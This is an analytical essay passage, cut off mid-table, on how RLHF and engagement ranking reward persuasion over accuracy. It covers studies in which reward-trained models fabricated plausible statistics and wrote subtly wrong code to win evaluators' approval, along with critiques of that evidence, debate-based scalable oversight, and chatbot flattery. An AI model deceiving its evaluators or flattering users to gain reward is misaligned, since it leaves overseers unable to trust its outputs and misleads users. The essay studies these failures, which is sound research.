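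The researchers trained small models with RLHF. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
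|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the second reward model, evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The errors had become harder to find after training. Lack of effort doesn't explain why the evaluators missed them, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model supplied plausible statistics and stuck to one line of argument. The trained programming model's wrong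 programs were more tangled and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, its wrong program passed all of these tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluators' first test.

Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that about 86 to 88% of the training examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only measure whether an argument sounded good. When they reproduced the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

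Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the shortened stories and the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the missing text, and only part of it held up with the newer model. Chandna and colleagues report that the original team said limited information was part of the design. That would be reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention that the stories were cut.

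The critics examined one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. The study still shows that people paid to be accurate accepted more wrong answers from models trained to convince. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF fails to improve accuracy, because the training mostly prevented models from earning rewards honestly. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

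*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating from its evaluators. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

### Making persuaders oppose each other

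One reply is that persuasion is harmful only when nobody argues back. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The debate is zero-sum, so each system can gain by exposing the other's errors.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a liar will usually lose to a competent opponent, and training should push both sides towards honesty. The judge only needs to recognise a flaw in an answer once someone points it out.

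"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either the passport or the faster service. The full list of considerations could be enormous, but good opponents will go straight to the one that decides the answer.

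An example shows how much checking this can save. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, so he asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice loses if she lied at the start, provided Bob can always find a half with a wrong count.

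*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents formal versions of the debate game and proves that the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even when its computing time is limited. The proofs assume a judge who follows a fixed procedure, which people don't do, and questions about traffic don't divide as neatly as a range of numbers.

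Irving and colleagues also require that debaters be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. In their one experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them. With six pixels shown, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

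### When more persuasive meant more accurate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models on hard questions from QuALITY. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations from it, and a program marked each one that really appeared in the text.

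For comparison, they used a single persuader, a setup researchers call consultancy. The judge questions one model as it argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one model argues for an answer and the user decides whether to accept it.

| Judge | No help | Single persuader | Two debaters |
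|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Even a single persuader helped on average, presumably because its quotations gave the judge some information about the story.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive without using an answer key. They mainly used best-of-N, which generates several responses and keeps the one that another model predicts the judge would rate highest. The language model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single persuaders with no opponent became more persuasive.

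The debaters' ratings may explain this. All the models argued better for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and this advantage grew with their general skill. Single persuaders improved most when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending the truth, so best-of-N improved them more when they defended a falsehood.

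The verified quotations probably explain much of this result. The researchers acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell. Even with them, human judges' mistakes in debate most often happened because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) mention two earlier experiments with human debaters on QuALITY, in which debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their own debates were longer and let the judge ask questions. When people did the debating, judges were more accurate than with a single persuader.

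### When both sides know the same things

A judge who can't read the story has an obvious reason to listen to the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. In most of them, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were usually more capable models.

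Debate beat a single persuader in every type of task, but the single persuader was wrong half the time by design, so a judge who answers alone is a better comparison. Against that baseline, debate clearly helped most judges when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Otherwise it brought little or no benefit, and the weakest judge did better without it. Letting the judge read the hidden text worked better than any debate about it.

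The researchers also let the single persuader choose which answer to defend, as a chatbot would. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where the judge had the same information, so a judge who always believed it would have been right that often. But the judges were about equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not. That makes their approval useless for teaching a model to be accurate, because by the covariance formula for RLHF, a reward unrelated to correctness can't make correct answers more common. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

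Kenton and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, but the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study and appeared mostly on questions with a hidden text. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made no significant difference to accuracy.

Neither study trained the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate on the hidden-story version of QuALITY. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgements, and the reward was its confidence in the debater's side. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a model to argue alone made it more convincing but had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

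The two kinds of training also taught different habits. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. Single persuaders apparently quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98). For single persuaders this correlation was only 0.51, so they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

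The opponent's rebuttals hardly seemed to matter, though. Average accuracy was 68% with a single persuader and 77% with debate, but it was 75% when the judge read arguments for both answers from persuaders who never saw each other's case. Debates with only opening statements also worked as well as longer ones. So most of the benefit came from comparing two cases, and this experiment offers little support for the idea that debate works because lies are easy to refute. Small models may not be good at refuting arguments.

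In his bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi found another hint that competition can favour accuracy and deception at once. He had debate instructions compete over 20 rounds and discarded the worst half each time. He rewarded instructions in one population for convincing the judge, and pairs of instructions in another for leading the judge to the correct answer. The instructions selected for persuasion lost less performance on new questions. In one set of runs, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate judgements. But in an example with a 7-billion-parameter model, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two rounds, so a longer contest might have ended differently.

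### Judges who start out wrong

Story questions are also convenient because nobody cares about the answers, whereas people who visit r/ChangeMyView usually do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) therefore tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who held differing beliefs about the pandemic. With debate, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, while language models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

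In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a study with 507 human participants on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not really change with a single persuader (51.3% to 48.8%).

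This result is encouraging but modest. With two possible answers, 57.6% isn't far above guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so judges who became confused and guessed would have improved by almost nine points. The two groups started ten points apart, which makes their gains hard to compare. The researchers tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. The paper still describes it as a benefit that transfers.

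The language models that served as judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Capable judges already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate can correct fewer mistakes and may persuade them to abandon correct answers. This matters for training because developers would need a model to judge most of the debates.

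Evidence on training with debate is still thin. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training against a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The other study, led by Kenton, found that debate training reduced the exploitation of reward errors compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues also cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues that, when the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

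Debate also works less well when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less reliable as the stronger system improved. So debate seems to work best when debaters know something the judge doesn't, can prove it with evidence they can't fake, and aren't too far ahead of the judge in ability.

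### A forum thread is a lopsided debate

The incentives in an r/ChangeMyView thread differ from those in Irving and colleagues' game. The poster is both a party to the dispute and its judge. His many challengers compete for his attention, but the forum's rules require all of them to argue against his view.

Suppose a reader notices that the study of forty cities doesn't exist. If she says so, she helps the poster keep his original opinion, so he has no change of view to reward. In a debate between AI systems, the opposing side would win by pointing out the same thing. The forum relies on the poster's suspicion, or on users who correct errors without reward. Many users do, and the poster also has a motive to check because he would probably like to keep his opinion, though the same motive can lead him to dismiss a real study.

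Nobody can work out the forum's equivalent of judge accuracy either, because forum posts come without known answers. Khan and colleagues could show that better persuaders led to more correct answers because every question about the stories had a known answer. Researchers could start with posts about settled facts, such as whether a particular city's journey times fell after it built bicycle lanes, but that would leave out posts about whether a policy is fair, which have no agreed answer to check against.

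## How engagement ranking on social platforms compares with model training

A Reddit thread orders a few dozen replies mostly by votes readers have already cast. The feeds on X and Facebook choose from thousands of posts and order them by predictions of how each reader will react. This is closer to RLHF than counting votes is, because a model learns to predict people's reactions and the software shows whatever scores highest. That selection amounts to best-of-N with a very large N.

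### How a feed orders posts

X publishes much of the code behind its For You feed, and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* follows a single request through the 2026 version. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some by accounts the person follows and some by strangers. A neural network called Phoenix, which X based on its Grok language model, makes about 60 predictions for each post. Most are probabilities that this particular person will like it, reply, copy its link, mute the author, report it and so on. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

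score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The software then adjusts each post's total score. Posts by strangers keep 75% of their score, for example, and an author's second post keeps 62.5% so that one person can't fill the feed. The software selects the 50 highest-scoring posts, removes any that break its visibility rules and shows 35. The reader's reactions to those posts help determine which posts become candidates next time.

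X's ranking formula weights the predicted probability that a particular reader will take each action on a post, and doesn't count the likes or reports the post has received. In August 2026 the weight was 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for a copied link, according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). Replies are much rarer than likes, so their predicted probability needs a larger weight to affect the total, and the difference in weights doesn't mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes. The weight for reporting a post was −234, which led people to claim wrongly that one report cancels 468 likes.

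Suppose two posts about bicycle lanes compete for the top of somebody's feed. One summarises a traffic study and the other calls cyclists parasites. Phoenix makes these (invented) predictions:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic study | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Insult | 6% | 1% | 5% |

With the August weights, the study scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.18 and the insult scores 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29, so the insult appears first. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the study would score 0.14 and the insult 0.09, so the study would appear first. The scores are equal at a reply weight of 2.25. In March 2023 the reply weight was 13.5, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. At that weight, the insult would score 2.7 times as much as the study.

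The order also depends on whether irritated readers reply, which raises the insult's score, or press "not interested", which lowers it. That button had a weight of −43.2 in August, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code. A predicted 0.5% chance that a reader would press it would take 0.216 off the insult's score and put it well below the study.

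Twitter, now X, first published the weights in its ranking formula in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He thought the formula was the most important part, but pointed out that outsiders can't determine from the formula or the code which kinds of post the site amplifies. That depends on the trained prediction models, which the company couldn't release without violating users' privacy, and on how users and the feed affect each other over time.

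### Authors learn from likes

A ranker can't show anything worse than what people have already written. But authors can see which of their posts do well and may write more posts like those.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine's summary, people who received more likes and retweets when they expressed moral outrage were more likely to express it in later tweets. A scandal could produce the same pattern by making people angrier and angry tweets more popular at the same time, so the researchers also ran experiments in simulated versions of Twitter. The experiments showed the same effect.

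The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* reports that people with politically moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes. Users in ideologically extreme networks responded less, perhaps because outrage was already normal there. Likes therefore seem to have the most influence on people who weren't especially outraged to begin with.

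This is recognisably reinforcement learning, with people in place of the chat model. Most people also post for reasons unrelated to likes, which presumably limits how much likes change what they post. A political party's social media team has fewer such reasons, because reaching people is its job.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the feed's ranking would change to favour posts from friends and family and posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". To do this, Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends. Mosseri added that goading people into commenting didn't count as meaningful interaction and that Facebook would continue to demote posts that did it.

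Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' wellbeing. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the *Wall Street Journal* reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe another motive, which they found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

Facebook measured the success of its feed with a point system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, more points than likes because it took them as a sign of a stronger emotional response.

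By some measures the change worked. Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. The company's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

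Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents harshly but that "you use what works".

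Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Peretti had a business interest in the ranking, and BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Traffic to Breitbart, a strongly partisan site, fell by 46%, so Facebook hadn't simply boosted the angriest publishers. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking.

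Facebook's own tests are better evidence. Its data scientists identified a part of its ranking formula that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of people. In early tests, giving this part less weight for health and civic posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. This suggests that the weighting, and not just the public mood, had been helping falsehoods spread.

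According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the fix on other topics but wouldn't launch it if it came with "a material tradeoff" in the interaction score. An internal Facebook experiment plan proposed judging a similar expansion by its effects on misinformation and inflammatory content, but also on "core growth metrics" that included the same score. A proposal to stop rewarding the wrong reactions could therefore be rejected for reducing them too much. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had a similar flaw.

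Facebook changed some of the weights. By September 2020, an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

Even so, Facebook's users may have preferred some ranking to none. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee asked whether ranking was good and answered "Probably". Usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. But the same employee argued that because ranking hides dull posts, people more readily add friends they barely know, and then share less that is personal. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

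### What ranking puts in front of people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared individual Twitter users' feeds with what they would have seen without the ranking, a comparison that Facebook's documents don't include. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and had a browser extension collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

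The comparison controls for whom people follow, which most earlier studies didn't. If someone follows twenty angry accounts, both the ranked and the chronological tweets will be angry, and the researchers attribute only the difference between them to ranking. They report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
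|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (+0.24 for both), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17). Participants made most of these judgments themselves, but GPT-4's labels for the tweets gave similar results.

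The last row is the most relevant to training on reactions. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet they liked its tweets only slightly more than the latest ones, and its political tweets less. An engineer who looked only at usage would have concluded that users wanted the angry political tweets.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer study of 715 X users. Researchers led by Ziv Epstein surveyed each user about 19 basic values, then compared the posts in their For You feed with those from accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with the user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. On r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh found that successful challengers tended to share the poster's values. Both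 results make sense because a person may well reply to an opponent's post without being persuaded by it.

Milli and colleagues also tried ordering the same tweets by whether the reader had said they wanted to see such tweets. This exploratory ranking contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility mostly avoided this problem. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that readers would want to see.

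The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it covered only one point in time. The chronological tweets may also be angrier than they would have been without ranking, because people posting had years to learn what the ranking rewarded and users had found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed. If so, the audit underestimates ranking's total effect. It also didn't measure whether the tweets were true.

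### What ranking does to beliefs

Field experiments do not consistently show that a more hostile feed makes people more hostile. The largest ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and, as Milli and colleagues summarise, found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party between two weeks and three months later. A companion experiment that showed people less reshared content also had no effect on polarised opinions, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

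These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking quickly radicalises people. They don't show that ranking is harmless, because each experiment changed only some users' feeds, so politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently. If ranking affects beliefs mainly by changing what authors produce, the participants with chronological feeds were still reading posts shaped by ranking.

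Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found one way that switching off a feed's ranking can fail to reveal an effect of having had it on. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some users therefore switched from chronological to ranked, some switched the other way, and others kept the feed they already had.

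Among X users on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to a passage from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* quoted on the blog werd.io. Switching the other way had little effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

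This could explain the results from Meta's platforms, since people there had used ranked feeds for years before anyone switched them off. But the experiments also differed in platform, year and owner, so other explanations are possible. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* also reports that opinions on current issues changed but party identification didn't.

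The X experiment also doesn't show that optimising for engagement caused the shift. The ranked feed showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. Engagement predictions might have produced that mix, but so might other parts of the system or the kinds of people who posted most on X in 2023. A change in which issues someone prioritises is also not a change in how accurate their beliefs are.

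Changing a feed's ranking in a particular direction may have more effect than turning the ranking off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned consenting users to an unaltered feed or to one of five alternative rankers, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to add news. It found statistically significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and active time on the platform, and the researchers say polarisation fell without sacrificing engagement. If this holds up, feeds can influence political attitudes, and platforms can keep their users without relying on hostility.

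There is good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see and what authors write. The evidence that it changes what people believe is newer, and the size of the effect seems to depend on the platform, the attitude in question and what people were reading before. AI persuasion experiments such as Hackenburg and colleagues' found clear effects after a single conversation, but a chatbot instructed to argue for one position has a very different task from a feed designed to get clicks.

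### The comparison with chatbots

Several researchers have treated engagement ranking and model training as versions of the same problem, and some have worked on both. Micah Carroll, for instance, co-authored both the Twitter audit and Williams and colleagues' study of chatbots that manipulate simulated users.

One explanation for the problem is that people sometimes choose in the moment what they wouldn't choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to make such users better off but can observe only their engagement.

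A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a platform can increase the time a user spends while making him worse off. He starts at 10 minutes a day on a feed and gets as much out of it as from 15 minutes of doing something else, a gain of 5 minutes. The platform adds clips that are hard to stop watching, and he now stays for 30 minutes but gets 32 minutes' worth, a gain of only 2. More clips keep him for an hour, from which he gets 55 minutes' worth, a loss of 5. Eventually he notices and deletes the app. The platform's graph of his daily use rises from 10 to 30 to 60 minutes and then falls to zero, with no earlier sign of a problem.

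If the platform had found better posts instead, he might have stayed for 20 minutes and got 30 minutes' worth of value. Engagement would have doubled here too, but so would his gain. Kleinberg and colleagues' main result is that more engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes. The platform can't tell which is happening from engagement alone.

This explains outrage on Twitter rather well, but flattery from chatbots less well, because many people who prefer a flattering answer aren't acting on impulse. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments still preferred the agreeing chatbot in a survey after their conversations, so asking them for a more considered judgement would have changed little. On Twitter, ranking by what people said they wanted replaced some of the outrage with tweets from their own side. A platform that fixes its engagement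 problem by asking users what they like could therefore end up with a problem closer to chatbot flattery. Michael Bernstein, senior author on the Stanford study, similarly warns against feeds that "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with".

Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, directly connects engagement ranking to AI alignment. He discusses software that chooses which reports an intelligence analyst should read. He accepts that engagement is a useful proxy for a report's value, since analysts tend to pay more attention to valuable reports. But if the software learns from clicks, it may show analysts more of what they already believe, and their clicks will then seem to confirm that it chose well. Stray thinks that any formal measure of value can probably be gamed, and that more capable systems will find more sophisticated ways to game it, such as changing what users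 want.

He also describes a slower loop in which an agency collects more information on the topics its analysts read about, and the new reports make those topics look even more important. Similarly, the Polish party's staff produced more of what Facebook had been showing people.

Stray noted that many simulations produce such loops, but that they typically assume people come to prefer whatever they see. He added that causal evidence from real platforms was scarce. His title also overstates what the system he describes could do. Software that only selects existing reports can mislead an analyst by leaving things out, but unlike a system that writes summaries, it can't make anything up.

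### Where the comparison holds

| | Social feed | Chatbot trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Everyone who scrolls, mostly by doing something other than rating | Paid annotators, voters on sites such as Arena, and the few users who press a rating button |
| What the system optimises | A weighted sum of predicted reactions | A reward model's prediction of what raters prefer |
| Where the content comes from | Posts that other people have written | New text from the model |
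| Readers | Often thousands for one post | Usually one for each answer |
| Other rewards and limits | Penalties for predicted mutes and reports, limits on repeated authors, visibility rules | Rewards for correct, safe or helpful answers, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model |
| Revenue | Mostly advertising | Often subscriptions, but Meta, which makes chatbots too, lives on advertising |

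The two are most alike in the second row. Phoenix does the job of a reward model, and X's weights serve the same purpose as the weights OpenAI uses to combine several rewards. In both cases, a small change to one weight can change which outputs score highest, even though no one's preferences have changed.

The difference in the first row leads to different typical failures. A reply counts in a post's favour even if its author is furious, so a feed that rewards replies tends to favour provocation. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has to pick the better one, and few people choose an answer that insults them. This helps explain why feeds are known for outrage and chatbots for flattery. The difference comes from which reaction is counted, and it would shrink if a developer trained a chatbot to get more replies, as Chai Research did with its rankers, or if a platform ranked posts by likes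 alone.

Feeds can also learn from far more data. Stray notes that few users adjust the controls on a recommender, and that Netflix moved from star ratings towards clicks and viewing time for this reason. Chatbot developers face the same temptation to use behavioural data. Users of Meta AI, for example, rarely leave a heart, but developers can measure the length of every conversation.

A chatbot has more room to exploit its raters than a feed-ranking system does because it can write new text. If nobody has posted a convincing fake study about bicycle lanes, a feed can't show one, but a chatbot can produce one on request and fit it to the reader's doubts. People on social platforms eventually write the missing posts, but they take longer, and many of them are unwilling to lie to get likes.

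Other readers of a public post can also point out that the study doesn't exist, which is much less likely to happen in a private conversation with a chatbot. But on X, that correction is a reply. If Phoenix learns that people tend to reply to posts like this one, it will predict more replies to the next one and score it higher. X seems to have noticed a related problem with posts that push people to reply. Mick reports that X now labels these posts and has written a rule not to count their predicted replies, though he couldn't confirm from the public code that the rule is active.

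In chatbot training, rewards for correctness can outweigh raters' mild preference for agreement, but X's published formula has no reward for correctness. It can penalise a post that people are likely to mute or report, but it doesn't penalise a false post that everybody enjoys. This difference is probably the strongest reason not to expect chatbots to become as bad as the worst feeds. It is also a reason to worry more about chatbots' answers to questions that have no automatic check, such as whether someone should apologise to his sister.

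Chatbot failures may be easier to reverse as well. OpenAI quickly restored the earlier GPT-4o. Facebook can change a ranking weight just as fast, but political parties will still know what worked for them. Similarly, X's users kept following the activists they had found. Still, restoring an old model doesn't help users who have already acted on bad advice.

### Time spent and return visits

Molly Crockett, senior author of the outrage study, called amplified outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model", since platforms optimise for engagement. Her study measured how people respond to likes and didn't compare business models, so this is an interpretation, though a plausible one for Facebook, which earned nearly all of its $86 billion in 2020 from selling users' attention to advertisers. But a company that charges a monthly fee gains nothing directly from a longer conversation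 and has to pay for the computing.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it added. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It expects people to keep paying for ChatGPT if it helps them.

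In the same statement, OpenAI says it checks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are also an engagement metric, though Chai's test showed that they differ from time spent. They don't prove usefulness, since users reportedly came back more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI was also describing how it judges the product, which leaves open what it rewards during training. It wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback since the GPT-4o update but didn't explain how, and it gave no figures on whether people take the breaks. An outsider can't tell from this whether training pushes its models to keep people coming back.

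Facebook's history is a reason for some caution here. In 2018 Zuckerberg also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and they did. But the company was trying to raise comments and daily use, and pursuing those goals filled the feed with arguments. A chatbot could also serve people badly without taking much of their time. For example, it could tell someone who describes a quarrel that he was in the right, and he could close the app satisfied after five minutes and return the next day.

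## Changing what is rewarded

Collecting more thumbs-up ratings or return visits won't reveal that a chatbot is flattering its users. A penalty for agreeing with false claims, a second AI that argues the other side and OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch are all meant to limit the harm from these flawed signals, while other fixes collect a different kind of signal.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

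On X, volunteer Community Notes contributors write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging, because just counting the ratings would favour whichever side had more raters.

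The method comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the program's original title. It predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. In practice, this scale runs roughly from the political left to the right. The product of the two factors is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it, and X publishes notes whose iₙ reaches 0.40.

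Suppose someone posts that bicycle lanes have doubled journey times, and the post gets two notes. The first calls the poster a mouthpiece for the car lobby, and the second links to the city's traffic counts. The same 50 people rate both notes, 40 from the cyclists' side (f = +1) and 10 from the drivers' side (f = −1).

| | Cyclists who found it helpful | Drivers who found it helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
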